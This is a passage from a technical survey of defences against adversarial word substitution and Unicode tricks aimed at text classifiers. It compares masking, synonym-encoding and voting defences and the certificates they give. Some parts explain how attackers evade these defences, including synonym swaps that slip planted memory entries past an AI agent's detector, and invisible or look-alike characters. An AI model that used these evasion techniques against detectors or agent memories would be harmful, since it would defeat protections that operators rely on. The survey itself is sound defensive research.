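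The order in which words are given codes also matters. If "laughable" came straight after "funny", it would become its own code, and "ridiculous" would then get the same code. The classifier could then tell praise from ridicule, but an attacker could change the code by replacing "hilarious" with its neighbour "ridiculous". Wang and colleagues found that a random order had little effect on clean accuracy but gave much weaker protection. Sorting only the 400 most frequent words was enough for BERT, while smaller networks needed about 5,000.

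### What SEM protects

Wang and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on encoded text: a convolutional network (CNN), two recurrent networks (LSTM and Bi-LSTM) and BERT. They then ran three attacks against each with the encoder in place, so the attacks were adaptive. Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy without SEM, then with it.

| Data and classifier | No attack | Greedy search | PWWS | Genetic |
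|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, CNN | 88.7 → 86.8 | 13.3 → 66.4 | 4.4 → 71.1 | 7.1 → 71.8 |
| Film reviews, LSTM | 87.3 → 86.8 | 8.3 → 72.2 | 2.2 → 77.3 | 2.6 → 77.0 |
| Film reviews, Bi-LSTM | 88.2 → 87.6 | 7.9 → 73.1 | 1.8 → 76.1 | 1.8 → 71.6 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 92.3 → 89.5 | 24.5 → 89.3 | 40.7 → 89.3 | 40.7 → 89.3 |
| News topics, CNN | 92.3 → 89.7 | 45.5 → 80.0 | 37.5 → 80.5 | 36.0 → 80.5 |
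| News topics, LSTM | 92.6 → 90.9 | 35.0 → 85.5 | 30.0 → 86.5 | 29.0 → 85.0 |
| News topics, Bi-LSTM | 92.5 → 91.4 | 40.0 → 87.5 | 29.0 → 87.5 | 30.5 → 87.0 |
| News topics, BERT | 94.6 → 94.1 | 66.5 → 88.5 | 68.0 → 88.5 | 58.5 → 88.5 |
| Question topics, CNN | 68.4 → 65.8 | 19.6 → 49.4 | 10.3 → 52.6 | 13.7 → 59.2 |
| Question topics, LSTM | 71.6 → 69.0 | 27.6 → 48.6 | 21.1 → 54.9 | 15.8 → 66.2 |
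| Question topics, Bi-LSTM | 72.3 → 70.2 | 24.6 → 53.4 | 17.3 → 57.2 | 13.0 → 63.2 |
| Question topics, BERT | 77.7 → 76.2 | 31.3 → 66.8 | 34.3 → 66.8 | 15.7 → 66.4 |

SEM lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 to 2.8 points and recovered most of the accuracy lost to the attacks. The attacks used samples of only 200 texts, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gains are far larger.

The main alternative to SEM was interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of outputs that any permitted substitution could produce and trains the network to classify correctly across that range. It did better than SEM in eight of the nine attacks on the CNN but worse in all nine on the LSTM. It also reduced the CNN's clean accuracy on film reviews to 78.6%. Wang and colleagues did not try it on BERT because the model is too large for the method to give useful bounds.

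In the same paper, an LSTM with adversarial training was 54.0–58.5% accurate on news topics when the attacks targeted it directly, and 86.0–89.5% accurate on adversarial examples made against undefended models. SEM scored 85.0–86.5% and 89.5–91.5% on the same two tests. The two defences would have looked almost equal if the paper had used only the second, static test.

To answer the objection that merging words loses distinctions, Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in news items with arbitrary dictionary words. An ordinary CNN's accuracy fell by only 2.4%. This is weak evidence for other tasks, because a news item about football has many words that reveal its topic, whereas a one-line film review may depend on a single adjective. Random replacement also differs from a merger that turns "laughable" into "funny" every time. The small drops in clean accuracy in the table are better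 evidence that harmful mergers are uncommon on these datasets.

### What SEM costs

Nearly all of the extra work in SEM happens before the classifier goes into use. The defender searches once for the neighbours of each dictionary word, then trains the classifier on encoded text. Wang and colleagues report that training on the question topics converged faster than usual because the encoded vocabulary is simpler.

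After that, each word needs one table lookup and each text one call to the classifier. In the cost formula, c_T is close to zero and N is 1, so the defended system needs practically the same computation to run as the undefended one. The general complaint that preprocessing is computationally heavy therefore applies least here. The main restriction is that the operator has to retrain the target model, and again whenever the clusters change.

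### Restoring suspicious words

Zhou and colleagues proposed DISP, which repairs the input using two models based on BERT, without changing the classifier. The first model reads the whole text and flags each token that an attacker seems to have altered. For each flagged token, the second model receives the two tokens on either side, with a blank between them, and predicts an embedding for the missing word. DISP then inserts the word whose embedding is nearest to the prediction. It uses an index for this search, so the search time grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

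On film-review sentences with swapped words, DISP raised BERT's accuracy from 65.6% to 77.8% without reducing clean accuracy. Its weak point was finding the altered words, since it flagged only 55% of them and about half of its flags were false alarms. When Zhou and colleagues restored the original word at every flagged position, accuracy rose only to 79.2%, so better guesses at the original words would have helped little.

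DISP did better on long film reviews, where it raised accuracy under attack from 86.2% to 93.5%, close to the 94.3% reached on clean text, even though it flagged only 21% of the swapped words. Changing other words in the text can apparently undo an attack too, and several later defences rely on this.

A wrong repair can also do harm. One attacked sentence praised a film as "painfully funny", with extra letters in several words. DISP restored "funny" as "silly", and the classifier labelled the review negative. Tasks that depend on exact wording are even harder to defend. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, word swaps reduced BERT's accuracy from 85.2% to 8.2%, and DISP raised it only to 51.1%. All these attacks were static and fairly weak, since each came from a sample of 50 random alterations of the text.

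DISP needs one extra run of BERT on the whole text and another short run for every flagged token. If the target model is also BERT, this at least doubles the computation. Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, left DISP out of their adaptive tests because running its extra models during an attack would have taken too much computation.

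### Replacing rare words with common ones

Mozes and colleagues noticed that attackers tend to replace common words with rare ones. In film reviews, a typical word that the genetic attack removed had occurred roughly 670 times in the training text, and a typical replacement about 40 times. Their defence, frequency-guided word substitution, reverses the pattern. For each word below a frequency threshold, it looks up synonyms in WordNet, a hand-built dictionary of word senses, and words with similar GloVe vectors. It then substitutes the most frequent candidate if that is more common than the original. In the earlier example, it changed "impertinent" back to "smart" and "odoriferous" back to "sweet".

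The method can also detect attacks by comparing the classifier's confidence in its first answer before and after the substitutions. A large drop marks the text as adversarial. Correction alone takes some lookups and one classifier call, while detection takes two calls.

The method raised RoBERTa's accuracy on film reviews attacked with PWWS from 41.0% to 75.4%, compared with 68.7% for DISP. Applying the substitutions to unattacked texts lowered its accuracy by 0.2 points on long reviews and 1.8 on single sentences.

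Detection is less practical than it appears from these figures, because the detector also flagged 9.3% of ordinary reviews. If 10 of every 1,000 reviews came from the genetic attack, of which the detector catches 81.5%, it would flag about 8 attacks and 92 ordinary reviews. Mozes and colleagues measured detection on equal numbers of attacked and ordinary texts, which hides this problem. When they used stricter thresholds that held false alarms to about 1% or 5%, the detector still caught between 33.6% and 90.0% of attacks on long reviews, depending on the attack and the threshold.

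In *Towards Trustworthy NLP* (2023), Ge, Hu and Zhao compared this defence with two spelling correctors from the previous section. They placed each in front of BERT and tested it on film-review sentences. One of the attacks, TextBugger, mostly edits characters but also swaps some words.

| In front of BERT | No attack | TextBugger | Genetic | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90.1% | 28.1% | 25.0% | 33.5% |
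| ScRNN | 88.4% | 76.8% | 41.9% | 47.6% |
| BERT-Defense | 87.3% | 81.8% | 52.5% | 57.5% |
| Frequency-guided substitution | 86.2% | 39.1% | 74.0% | 75.4% |
| UMPS | 89.6% | 83.1% | 80.3% | 82.3% |

The correctors work well against TextBugger but poorly against word substitution, and the reverse is true of frequency-guided substitution. The table also includes the classification results missing from BERT-Defense's original experiments.

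UMPS, Ge and colleagues' own defence, covers both kinds of attack. It first repairs words outside the vocabulary with a language model. It then finds the 10% of words that most influence the classifier and tries WordNet synonyms for each, keeping whichever makes the sentence most natural according to GPT-2, another language model. Ge and colleagues say that this takes little computation and puts no burden on the target model. However, finding the influential words involves computing the classifier's gradients at 100 steps by default, which for BERT would take far more computation than one ordinary call.

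### Random substitution

A fixed encoding gives an attacker a target that doesn't change. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (Wang and Wang, 2020) instead replaced randomly chosen words with random synonyms. It made new substitutions in every round of training, so the classifier learnt that many variants of a text share one label, and again for each input when the classifier was in use. Like SEM, random substitution encoding requires retraining, but after that each input needs only some lookups and one call to the classifier.

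Against PWWS, it raised an LSTM's accuracy on film reviews from 26.3% to 82.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 88.8% to 87.0%. Wang and Wang conclude that it generally outperforms SEM, which scored 77.3% against PWWS. But they copied SEM's scores from the earlier paper, where the attack was evidently much stronger: it cut the undefended LSTM's accuracy to 2.2%, compared with 26.3% in their own test. The comparison therefore doesn't show which defence is better.

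Wang, Xiong and He's method, randomized substitution and vote (RS&V), needs no retraining. It makes 25 copies of the input text, replaces 60–80% of the eligible words in each with random synonyms, and adds up the classifier's scores for the copies to get a combined answer. If this differs from the classifier's answer for the input text, RS&V treats the text as adversarial and returns the combined answer. The idea is that an attacker's replacements work only in combination, so disturbing some of them breaks the attack. In a preliminary test on news items, blanking out 40% of the words at random corrected the classifier's answers for half of the adversarial examples, while accuracy on unattacked texts stayed above 90%.

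They also tested frequency-guided substitution against an attacker who could query the complete system, which its inventors had not done. The figures are for a CNN on news topics:

| Attack | No defence | Frequency-guided, static | Frequency-guided, adaptive | RS&V, static | RS&V, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 43.6% | 76.2% | 48.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| PWWS | 37.1% | 75.8% | 45.4% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
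| PSO | 36.4% | 76.2% | 42.7% | 86.8% | 84.8% |

Frequency-guided substitution lost most of its benefit against the adaptive attack, probably because the attacker could switch to common words. Mozes and colleagues had left this possibility open, though in their preliminary tests attackers restricted to equally frequent replacements succeeded much less often because they had fewer candidates.

RS&V held up much better. Wang and colleagues suggest that its randomness makes it hard for an attacker to tell which replacement helped. An attacker could reduce this noise by repeating each query and averaging the answers, but that would take many more queries. RS&V itself calls the classifier 26 times for each text, although Wang and colleagues found that accuracy was already stable with 10 copies.

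| Defence | Retraining | Preparation | Work for each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEM | Yes | Cluster the dictionary | Lookups, 1 call |
| DISP | No | Train two BERT-based models | 1 BERT run on the text, 1 short run per flagged token, 1 call |
| Frequency-guided substitution | No | Count words and list synonyms | Lookups, 1 call to correct or 2 to detect |
| Random substitution encoding | Yes | List synonyms | Random lookups, 1 call |
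| RS&V | No | List synonyms | Random lookups for 25 copies, 26 calls |

### When the attacker uses a different list

All these defences except DISP depend on a list of synonyms, and an attacker can use a different one. In the SEM experiments, the attackers and the encoder both used synonyms from counter-fitted GloVe. Wang and colleagues did this to compare the defences fairly, but it also meant that most of the attackers' swaps fell within clusters that SEM had already merged. Li and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that defenders know the attacker's synonyms, and in their 2021 comparison of defences they barred defenders from using the attacker's list.

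Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, show how far such lists can differ. For words an attack had changed in news items, they collected 30 candidate replacements from each of several sources and checked them against WordNet. On average, only 1.2 of the 30 candidates from counter-fitted GloVe were WordNet synonyms in any sense of the word, and only 0.4 were when BERT filled the gap. A defender who relied on WordNet alone would have had almost none of these candidates on the list.

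A defender could reply that most of these candidates are not synonyms, so the resulting texts are not proper adversarial examples. Chiang and Lee largely support this. Even among 26,600 replacements that PWWS had taken from WordNet, only 20.2% fitted the sense of the original word, while 75.4% fitted a different sense of it, as "impertinent" does for "smart". This weakens the claims made for the attacks more than it helps a working filter, because a spammer can accept an odd word if readers still understand the message.

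Random substitution did better in the tests with differing lists than this overlap would suggest. RS&V combines WordNet with counter-fitted GloVe, while the PSO attack finds its replacements through sememes, basic units of meaning that several words can share. On film reviews, PSO reduced BERT's accuracy to 5.6%, and RS&V restored it to 88.5%. Against PWWS, whose WordNet synonyms are on RS&V's list, the restored accuracy was almost the same, at 88.2%. These attacks were static, but the result makes sense because RS&V can break an attack by changing words that the attacker never touched. SEM has no similar way to recover when a replacement lies outside the original word's cluster, because the classifier then receives a different code.

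Enlarging SEM's clusters covers more of the attacker's words, but clusters that are too large also include words with different meanings. In Wang and colleagues' tests on film reviews, accuracy under attack therefore rose until δ reached 0.5 and then fell.

Attackers who use only true synonyms can weaken defences that look for unusual text instead of merging words. *MEMSAD* (2026) describes a detector that uses embeddings to find entries that an attacker has planted in an AI agent's memory. If one synonym moves an entry's embedding by at most ε, then r synonyms change its retrieval score by at most rε, so the agent still finds the planted entry. Against one attack, the detector caught 20% of the original entries but none after the attacker substituted synonyms. Adding a comparison of short letter sequences, which synonyms change, raised detection to 60% before substitution and 40% after.

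### Substitution without synonyms

A defender can also substitute words without a synonym list. *Lexicon-Based Random Substitute and Word-Variant Voting Models for Detecting Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) replaces about a third of the words, apart from common function words, with random words from the training data, regardless of meaning. It makes nine such copies of the text and averages the classifier's answers. Fewer than five copies gave too little variety, and increasing the number to 15 added little.

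This lexicon substitution restored accuracy to 83.7% on average across two sets of reviews, three classifiers and three attacks, one of which took its replacement words from BERT. RS&V averaged 75.7% and frequency-guided substitution 70.3%, though both did better than it on reviews of businesses. The average still suggests that much of the benefit of random substitution comes from disrupting the attacker's choices rather than recovering the original meaning.

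Lexicon substitution reduces overhead, as the paper says, but mainly during preparation, because the defender no longer has to compute a synonym table. Each input still needs nine calls to the classifier, fewer than RS&V's 26 but far more than SEM's one. The paper discusses the resulting delay but does not measure it.

Its second method, word-variant voting, runs lexicon substitution, RS&V and frequency-guided substitution on the same text and combines their answers with a small trained classifier. The best version restored accuracy to 93.2%. If RS&V keeps its original 25 copies, the method takes about 35 calls for each text (9 + 25 + 1), and the paper describes it as poorly suited to large or real-time systems. The combining classifier was also trained on examples of the same three attacks used to test it, so its accuracy against an unfamiliar attack could be lower.

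## Random masking and voting: the computational price of a guarantee, from 2020

RS&V's vote over 25 altered copies held up well against the attacks that its developers tried, but their tests could not rule out a better attack. Randomised smoothing also takes a vote over altered copies, and it adds a certificate: a proof, holding with a stated probability, that no change of up to a given size can overturn the result. Researchers first developed the method for images, where they added noise to the pixels or blanked most of them out. For text, it has three steps:

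1. Make N copies of the input and alter each one at random.
2. Classify every copy and take the most common answer.
3. Calculate from the size of the majority how many changed words it could withstand.

The proof only requires a limit on how many of the random copies an attacker's edit can affect, so there is no need to check every possible edit, which would be impossible for a long text.

### SAFER and the list of synonyms

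In the version by Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, the random alteration replaces each word with a word from a list of up to 100 related ones. Suppose an attacker swaps "film" for "movie". If the two words have the same list, the swap achieves nothing, because the copies still come from the same pool. If the lists share 95 of their 100 words, the swap can affect at most 5% of the copies. Three such swaps can affect at most 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%, so a classifier with two labels keeps its answer if the majority exceeds 50 + 14.3 = 64.3%. With any number of labels, the condition is

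winner's share − runner-up's share > 2(1 − q₁q₂…q_R)

where R is the number of words that the attacker may change and q is the smallest overlap between a word's list and the list of any of its synonyms. Ye and colleagues allowed the attacker to change every word. They could still issue certificates because they built the lists by following chains of synonyms, so that all the words in a small group share one list and have q = 1. SEM gives such a group a single code for much the same reason.

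The TextFooler attack reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 91% to 20.1%. With SAFER, BERT classified 87.35% of the reviews correctly and with a certificate. On the same kind of small network, SAFER scored 81.16%, compared with 79.74% for the best result from interval bound propagation. SAFER certified only 24.92% of product reviews with five possible labels.

The lists need to be long enough to overlap but not so long that they destroy the meaning. With 20 words per list, the small network's clean accuracy on film reviews was 88.47%, but its certified accuracy was only 65.58%. With 1,000 words, clean accuracy fell to 67.54% and certified accuracy was about the same, at 65.13%. The default of 100 words gave the best certified accuracy.

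SAFER needs many copies because it estimates the vote shares from a sample. Ye and colleagues drew 5,000 copies of each text and accepted a 1% chance of error. Under their formula, the winning label's lead in a two-label task must then be 4.6 percentage points larger than the condition above requires. With 100 copies, the extra lead would be 32.6 points, and few texts would qualify for the guarantee.

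The certificate covers only swaps from the synonym list that SAFER assumes the attacker will use, not misspellings or replacements from another source. The previous section showed how little such lists can overlap. As a simple remedy, Ye and colleagues suggested adding an "unknown word" symbol to every word's list.

### Masking words instead of replacing them

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced RanMASK, and Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) published a fuller version under the same title. RanMASK replaces a fixed share of the words in each copy of the input with BERT's mask symbol. BERT handles these gaps better than most classifiers would, but the operator still has to retrain it on masked text. The defence needs no synonym list because a masked word cannot affect the answer, whether it is a synonym, a misspelling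 or nonsense.

The certificate follows from a counting argument about a text of h words, where k words stay visible in each copy and an attacker can change d words.

1. There are C(h, k) ways to choose which k words stay visible. (C(h, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of h.)
2. In C(h − d, k) of them, all the visible words are ones that the attacker left alone.
3. For those choices, the masked copy of the altered text is identical to the masked copy of the original, so the classifier gives the same answer to both.
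4. The attacker can therefore influence only the remaining share of the copies, which is

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

Let p be the share of all possible masked copies of the original text that receive the winning answer. In the worst case, the attacker flips every copy that shows a changed word, and p falls by Δ. The answer survives if p − Δ is still more than one half. Nobody can classify every possible copy, so the defender takes a random sample and calculates a lower bound on p that holds with a chosen probability. The condition for a certificate is then

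lower bound on p > 0.5 + Δ

Zeng and colleagues use a slightly looser test, which multiplies Δ by β, the probability that a copy gets the winning answer given that at least one of the changed positions is visible. The attacker cannot take a copy away from the majority if it already had a different answer, so β is usually below 1. The condition above is the conservative form, which sets β = 1, as an earlier defence for images did.

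In practice, Zeng and colleagues set β equal to the estimate of p. They justify this by repeatedly choosing the changed positions at random and finding that the average β is very close to p. But an attacker does not choose positions at random. If the answer depends on two particular words, copies that show them are right more often than average, so β for those positions is larger than p and the looser test can overstate the guarantee. Only the conservative form holds for every choice of positions.

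### How many copies a certificate needs

For example, suppose a news item has 40 words, each copy shows 4 of them, and we allow a 0.1% chance that the certificate is wrong. If all N copies get the same answer, the lower bound on p, the share of all possible copies that get this answer, is 0.001^(1/N). This is the value of p at which the probability of N copies all getting that answer, p^N, equals 0.001.

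| Words changed (d) | Copies that can show a change (Δ) | Lower bound needed | Copies needed if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 14 |
| 2 | 19.2% | 69.2% | 19 |
| 3 | 27.7% | 77.7% | 28 |
| 4 | 35.5% | 85.5% | 45 |
| 5 | 42.7% | 92.7% | 92 |
| 6 | 49.3% | 99.3% | 924 |
| 7 | 55.2% | over 100% | impossible |

Certifying a prediction against a few changed words takes fairly little computation. Certifying it against six takes ten times as many masked copies as certifying it against five, because the sample must be large enough to establish that the classifier almost never gives any other answer. No sample is large enough for seven, since more than half of the copies could leave a changed word unmasked.

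A certificate requires more copies when some of them disagree with the majority. A single disagreeing copy raises the requirement for five words from 92 copies to 123. If 5% of all possible copies disagree, the defender typically needs more than a thousand, because p is then only slightly above the required 92.7% and a small sample can't distinguish the two figures. If 8% disagree, p is below 92.7%, so extra copies don't help. The defender also has to fix N in advance, because drawing more copies until the test passes would push the true error rate above the stated one.

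Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 masked copies of each text to find the answer and another 5,000 to certify it, with a 5% chance of error. At the 20 milliseconds per call assumed earlier for a small classifier, the 6,000 calls take two minutes of computing time per text. Masking itself takes almost no computing time, so c_T in the formula is close to zero and N accounts for nearly all of the overhead.

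An operator who wants only an answer can use fewer copies, and Zeng and colleagues used 100 when they tested RanMASK against attacks. But the certificate applies to a vote over all possible copies, and a smaller vote can give a different answer. Suppose an attack within the certified limit leaves 51% of the possible copies with the right answer. The full vote is still right, but the majority in a vote of 100 random copies is wrong nearly 40% of the time.

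### What RanMASK certifies and what it costs in accuracy

Hiding more words makes each copy less likely to show a changed word, but it also removes information the classifier needs. Zeng and colleagues measured both effects on 1,000 news items, with RoBERTa as the classifier. They reported the median number of words that RanMASK could certify, counting misclassified texts as failures. The last column of the table applies their condition to a news item of average length (43 words), assuming that all copies agree.

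| Words masked | Clean accuracy | Reported median certificate | Most that the condition permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 word | 0 words |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 words | 1 word |
| 70% | 94.5% | 2 words | 1 word |
| 80% | 92.0% | 3 words | 2 words |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 words | 6 words |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 words | 12 words |

Several of the reported figures are higher than the condition permits. With 40% of the words masked, a changed word is visible in about 60% of the copies, which is enough to overturn even a unanimous vote, so RanMASK cannot certify a text against even one changed word. The discrepancy probably comes from the published procedure, which starts at zero changed words, raises the number by one each time the text passes the test, and returns the first number that fails instead of the last that passed. If the experiments followed it, every reported certificate is one word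 too high, and the main result for news items, which the paper gives as five words for over half of the texts, should be four.

RanMASK loses more accuracy on SST-2, the set of film-review sentences, where a single word often decides the label. Clean accuracy fell from 92.4% with 30% of the words masked to 81.4% with 80% masked. At 90%, it was 49.6%, no better than guessing. Zeng and colleagues explain the loss with a sentence whose only positive word is "love". If RanMASK masks more than half of the words, most copies do not contain "love", and the majority vote is wrong however many copies there are.

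A longer certificate is not even desirable for such sentences, because the proof covers any replacement, including one that reverses the meaning. A classifier with a certificate for the word "love" would have to give the same answer after an attacker, or an honest reviewer, changed it to "hate". This matters less for news items, whose topic seldom depends on one word.

Certificates also cover a smaller share of the words in longer texts. When RanMASK masks a fixed share ρ of a long text, the chance that a copy hides all d changed words is roughly ρ^d. At 90% masking, this chance is 53% for six words and 48% for seven, so the limit is about six words whether the text has 40 words or 400. Leaving four words visible in a 400-word review would raise the limit, but four words are rarely enough to judge the review.

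### The 2021 comparison

Li and colleagues included both defences in their comparison on BERT. They gave SAFER a synonym list taken from a different embedding than the attackers' list and averaged the classifier's scores over 100 copies of each news item. FreeLB++, their own form of adversarial training, searches further from the original text for difficult examples than FreeLB, described earlier. The BERT-Attack column gives results for an attack that uses BERT to generate replacement words.

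| Defence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack | Calls per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 19.1% | 23.5% | 27.2% | 1 |
| SAFER | 94.3% | 31.8% | 41.2% | 39.3% | 100 |
| RanMASK, 90% masked | 91.7% | 37.9% | 45.0% | 49.5% | 100 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | 55.9% | 41.8% | 1 |

RanMASK roughly doubled BERT's accuracy under attack but lowered its clean accuracy by 2.8 points. Against TextFooler, it reduces total errors only if attackers send more than about 13% of the inputs. SAFER improved accuracy under attack by less but lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points, so its threshold is about 1.6%. FreeLB++ did better than both against two of the three attacks, improved clean accuracy, and needed only one model call per answer. RanMASK was the best defence against the third attack, BERT-Attack. The comparison is unlikely to be biased against RanMASK,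 since several of its developers took part.

On long film reviews, where Li and colleagues used only 16 copies, the ranking of the two voting defences reversed. Under TextFooler, accuracy was 39.5% with SAFER and 22.0% with RanMASK. SAFER's 39.5% is far below the certified accuracy of 87.35% that Ye and colleagues had reported for film reviews. The certificate may still have been correct, because it covered only swaps from an assumed synonym list and the attackers here used a different one. On news items, Li and colleagues found that giving SAFER the attackers' synonyms raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 31.8% to 46.6%.

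How the system combines the copies affects accuracy even more. The figures above come from averaging the classifier's scores. Switching to a majority vote raised SAFER's accuracy under TextFooler from 31.8% to 78.6%, and RanMASK's from 37.9% to 47.9%. For a version of RanMASK that masked only 5% of the words, accuracy rose from 21.5% to 68.6%, although masking so few words cannot certify a prediction against even one changed word.

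When the copies differ little, nearly all of them give the same answer, so the vote may stay at 100 to 0 even after one or two harmful replacements. TextFooler then can't tell which replacements help, so it stops, even when a combination of them would have worked. Li and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both therefore recommend averaging for research and accept voting for deployed systems. Voting does make attacks harder in practice, but the high scores don't show that successful attacks are rare.

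In *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023) found a related effect: attacks succeeded more often when the classifier's predictions were averaged over more masked copies. With one random word masked, attacks succeeded 86.65% of the time against a single copy and 100% of the time against 50 copies. With five words masked, the rate rose from 68.35% to 96.26%. Random noise had confused the attack, and averaging removed the noise. These tests masked far fewer words than RanMASK does at a 90% masking rate, but they show that light masking gives little protection once predictions are averaged over many copies. A certificate needs many copies, which also give an attacker a clearer signal.

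### Attempts to reduce the number of copies

Moon and colleagues' own method, RSMI, reduces the number of copies by stopping early when the answer is clear. It adds random noise inside the classifier, so it is not purely a preprocessing defence. It also masks words that strongly influence the answer, since an attacker is likely to have changed those. The classifier first makes five predictions. The system returns the answer if all five agree, because no smaller majority of so few votes passes its statistical test. Otherwise it masks the text in 50 different ways and combines the new predictions.

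If a share s of the texts needs the second step, the average number of predictions per text is 5 + 50s. When 10% of the texts need it, the average is 10, compared with 55 when all of them do. However, the predictions tend to disagree on attacked texts, so an attacker can force the system to make all 55. In a timing test on question-and-answer sentence pairs, RSMI took 3.5 times as long as an ordinary classifier. Moon and colleagues attribute most of the extra time to finding the influential words, which requires gradients.

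RSMI raised RoBERTa's accuracy on news items under TextFooler from 23.9% to 74.1%, with a clean accuracy of 94.3%. These tests averaged the scores in the second step so that the attack had access to them. But RSMI's guarantee is much less useful than RanMASK's. It applies to all texts within a certain distance of the original in the classifier's embedding space, and Moon and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker's text may lie outside that distance.

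Early stopping would save less for a system that has to certify that its answer withstands a given number of changed words. Five agreeing copies can produce a quick answer, but with a 0.1% chance of error they give a lower bound on p of only 25%, which is too low for a certificate. Even ten agreeing copies barely establish that the answer has a majority, and a certificate must also allow for the attacker's changes.

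*MaskPure* (Gietz and Kalita, 2024) avoids retraining the classifier. It makes 11 copies of the input, masks 30% of the words in each, and fills the gaps with a second BERT model, which the operator trains on typical text for the task. The classifier then labels each completed copy, and the system takes a vote. If one run fills all the gaps in a copy, each answer takes 11 runs of the gap-filler and 11 of the classifier. These 22 runs are far fewer than the 100 that RanMASK used in its tests, but they still require about 22 times the computation of an undefended BERT classifier.

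The result again depends on how the system reports the vote. These figures are for BERT on news items, with new attacks for each version of the defence. The DeepWordBug attack edits letters.

| Output of MaskPure | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.9% | 16.5% | 37.1% |
| Average of the scores | 95.6–96.3% | 53.5% | 68.9% |
| Share of votes for each label | 95.6–95.9% | 69.3% | 79.2% |
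| Winning label only | 95.6–95.7% | 84.0% | 87.8% |

All three versions process the same copies in the same way, so the 30-point difference under TextFooler comes from how much the attacker can observe. Gietz and Kalita conclude that the field needs attacks better suited to majority votes. They also compare these figures with 68.6% for RanMASK under TextFooler, which matches the published result for the version that masks only 5% of the words and takes a majority vote. With averaged scores, MaskPure still improved accuracy by 37 points and barely reduced clean accuracy. It is therefore a useful defence against these attacks, though weaker than its best figures suggest.

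Its certificates are less convincing. Gietz and Kalita adapt the RanMASK proof, which still works because identical masked copies remain identical after the same model fills their gaps. They report a median certificate of one word at masking rates of 10–50% and two words at 60–70%. But at the 30% rate used in the attack tests, a changed word is visible in 70% of the copies, so the proof can't certify even one changed word. The reported figures are probably one word too high, as RanMASK's are. The amount of computation depends largely on the number of copies, since a model has to process masked positions as well as visible ones, although Gietz and Kalita argue that lower masking rates reduce it.

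*RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to search engines, where an attacker edits a document to change its position in the results. It replaces the ranking model with a smoothed version that scores many masked copies of the text. The paper presents this as a way to avoid checking every possible altered document, a number that grows exponentially with the length of the text. Scoring the copies takes less computation than exhaustive checking, but much more than ordinary ranking. If a search engine scores 100 documents for a query and makes 100 copies of each, it needs 10,000 scores instead of 100. SmoothLLM, covered in a later section, has a similar problem with chat models, where every call takes a lot of computation.

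### Edits outside the certificate

A certificate for changes to d words gives no assurance about changes to d + 1. The attackers in the 2021 comparison could change about 13 words in a news item of average length. At 90% masking, RanMASK can certify at most about six, and usually fewer. This is why RanMASK could certify more than half of the news items and still be only 37.9% accurate under TextFooler. An operator can make the certificate more relevant by limiting how much an attacker can change, but this is rarely possible when the attacker writes the whole text.

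The proof also assumes that the original and altered texts have the same number of words, with each changed word replacing the one in the same position. An attacker who inserts a word breaks this assumption. Zeng and colleagues suggest adding a blank to the original for every inserted word and counting each as one change. The certificate then applies to the original with blanks in it, which helps only if the classifier labels that text the same way as the original. They state that RanMASK cannot certify against deletions, because the defender doesn't know which words are missing or how many. A stray space, which was an effective edit against spelling correctors, turns one word into two, so it counts as a replacement and an insertion.

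Paraphrases are even further from what the proof covers, because rewriting a whole sentence can keep its meaning but change the word in nearly every position and add several more. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) tested RanMASK on news items against MAYA, an attack that rewrites phrases as well as replacing words. Accuracy fell to 19.8%, and the attack succeeded on 78.0% of the texts after about 201 queries each.

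## Cleaning Unicode text and reading it as an image, from 2021

An attacker can change how a text is encoded without changing the words a reader sees. Readers won't notice even if every word is altered, so the attack can change far more words than a RanMASK certificate can cover. Simple rules undo most of these edits with little computation, but they can also damage legitimate text, especially in languages other than English.

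### Code points and glyphs

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard used for nearly all text on the web, gives every character a number called a code point. For example, the Latin letter "a" is U+0061. A font then supplies a glyph, the shape that appears on the screen.

Code points and glyphs do not match one to one. *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) gives the example of the emoji for a face with spiral eyes, which looks like one character but consists of three code points: a face with crossed-out eyes, an invisible "zero-width joiner" and a dizzy symbol. Different code points can also look the same. The Cyrillic letter "а" (U+0430), for example, usually looks exactly like the Latin one. Two texts can therefore look identical to a reader but give a model different input, because the tokenizer groups code points, not glyphs, into tokens.

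### Four kinds of hidden edit

*Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) described four ways to exploit this gap. The examples below come from the fuller account in Boucher's *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains* (2024).

| Class | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Inserts characters that have no glyph | A Google search for "The meaning of life" found about 990 million results, but none after the addition of 250 zero-width joiners |
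| Look-alikes (homoglyphs) | Replaces a letter with a similar one, often from another alphabet | Given "paypal" with a Cyrillic "а", Google Translate returned "папа", the Russian for "dad" |
| Reordering | Stores characters in the wrong order and adds control characters that display them in the right one | An instruction to send money to account 1234 named account 4321 in the French translation |
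| Deletion | Inserts a character followed by a backspace | The screen shows neither, but the model receives both |

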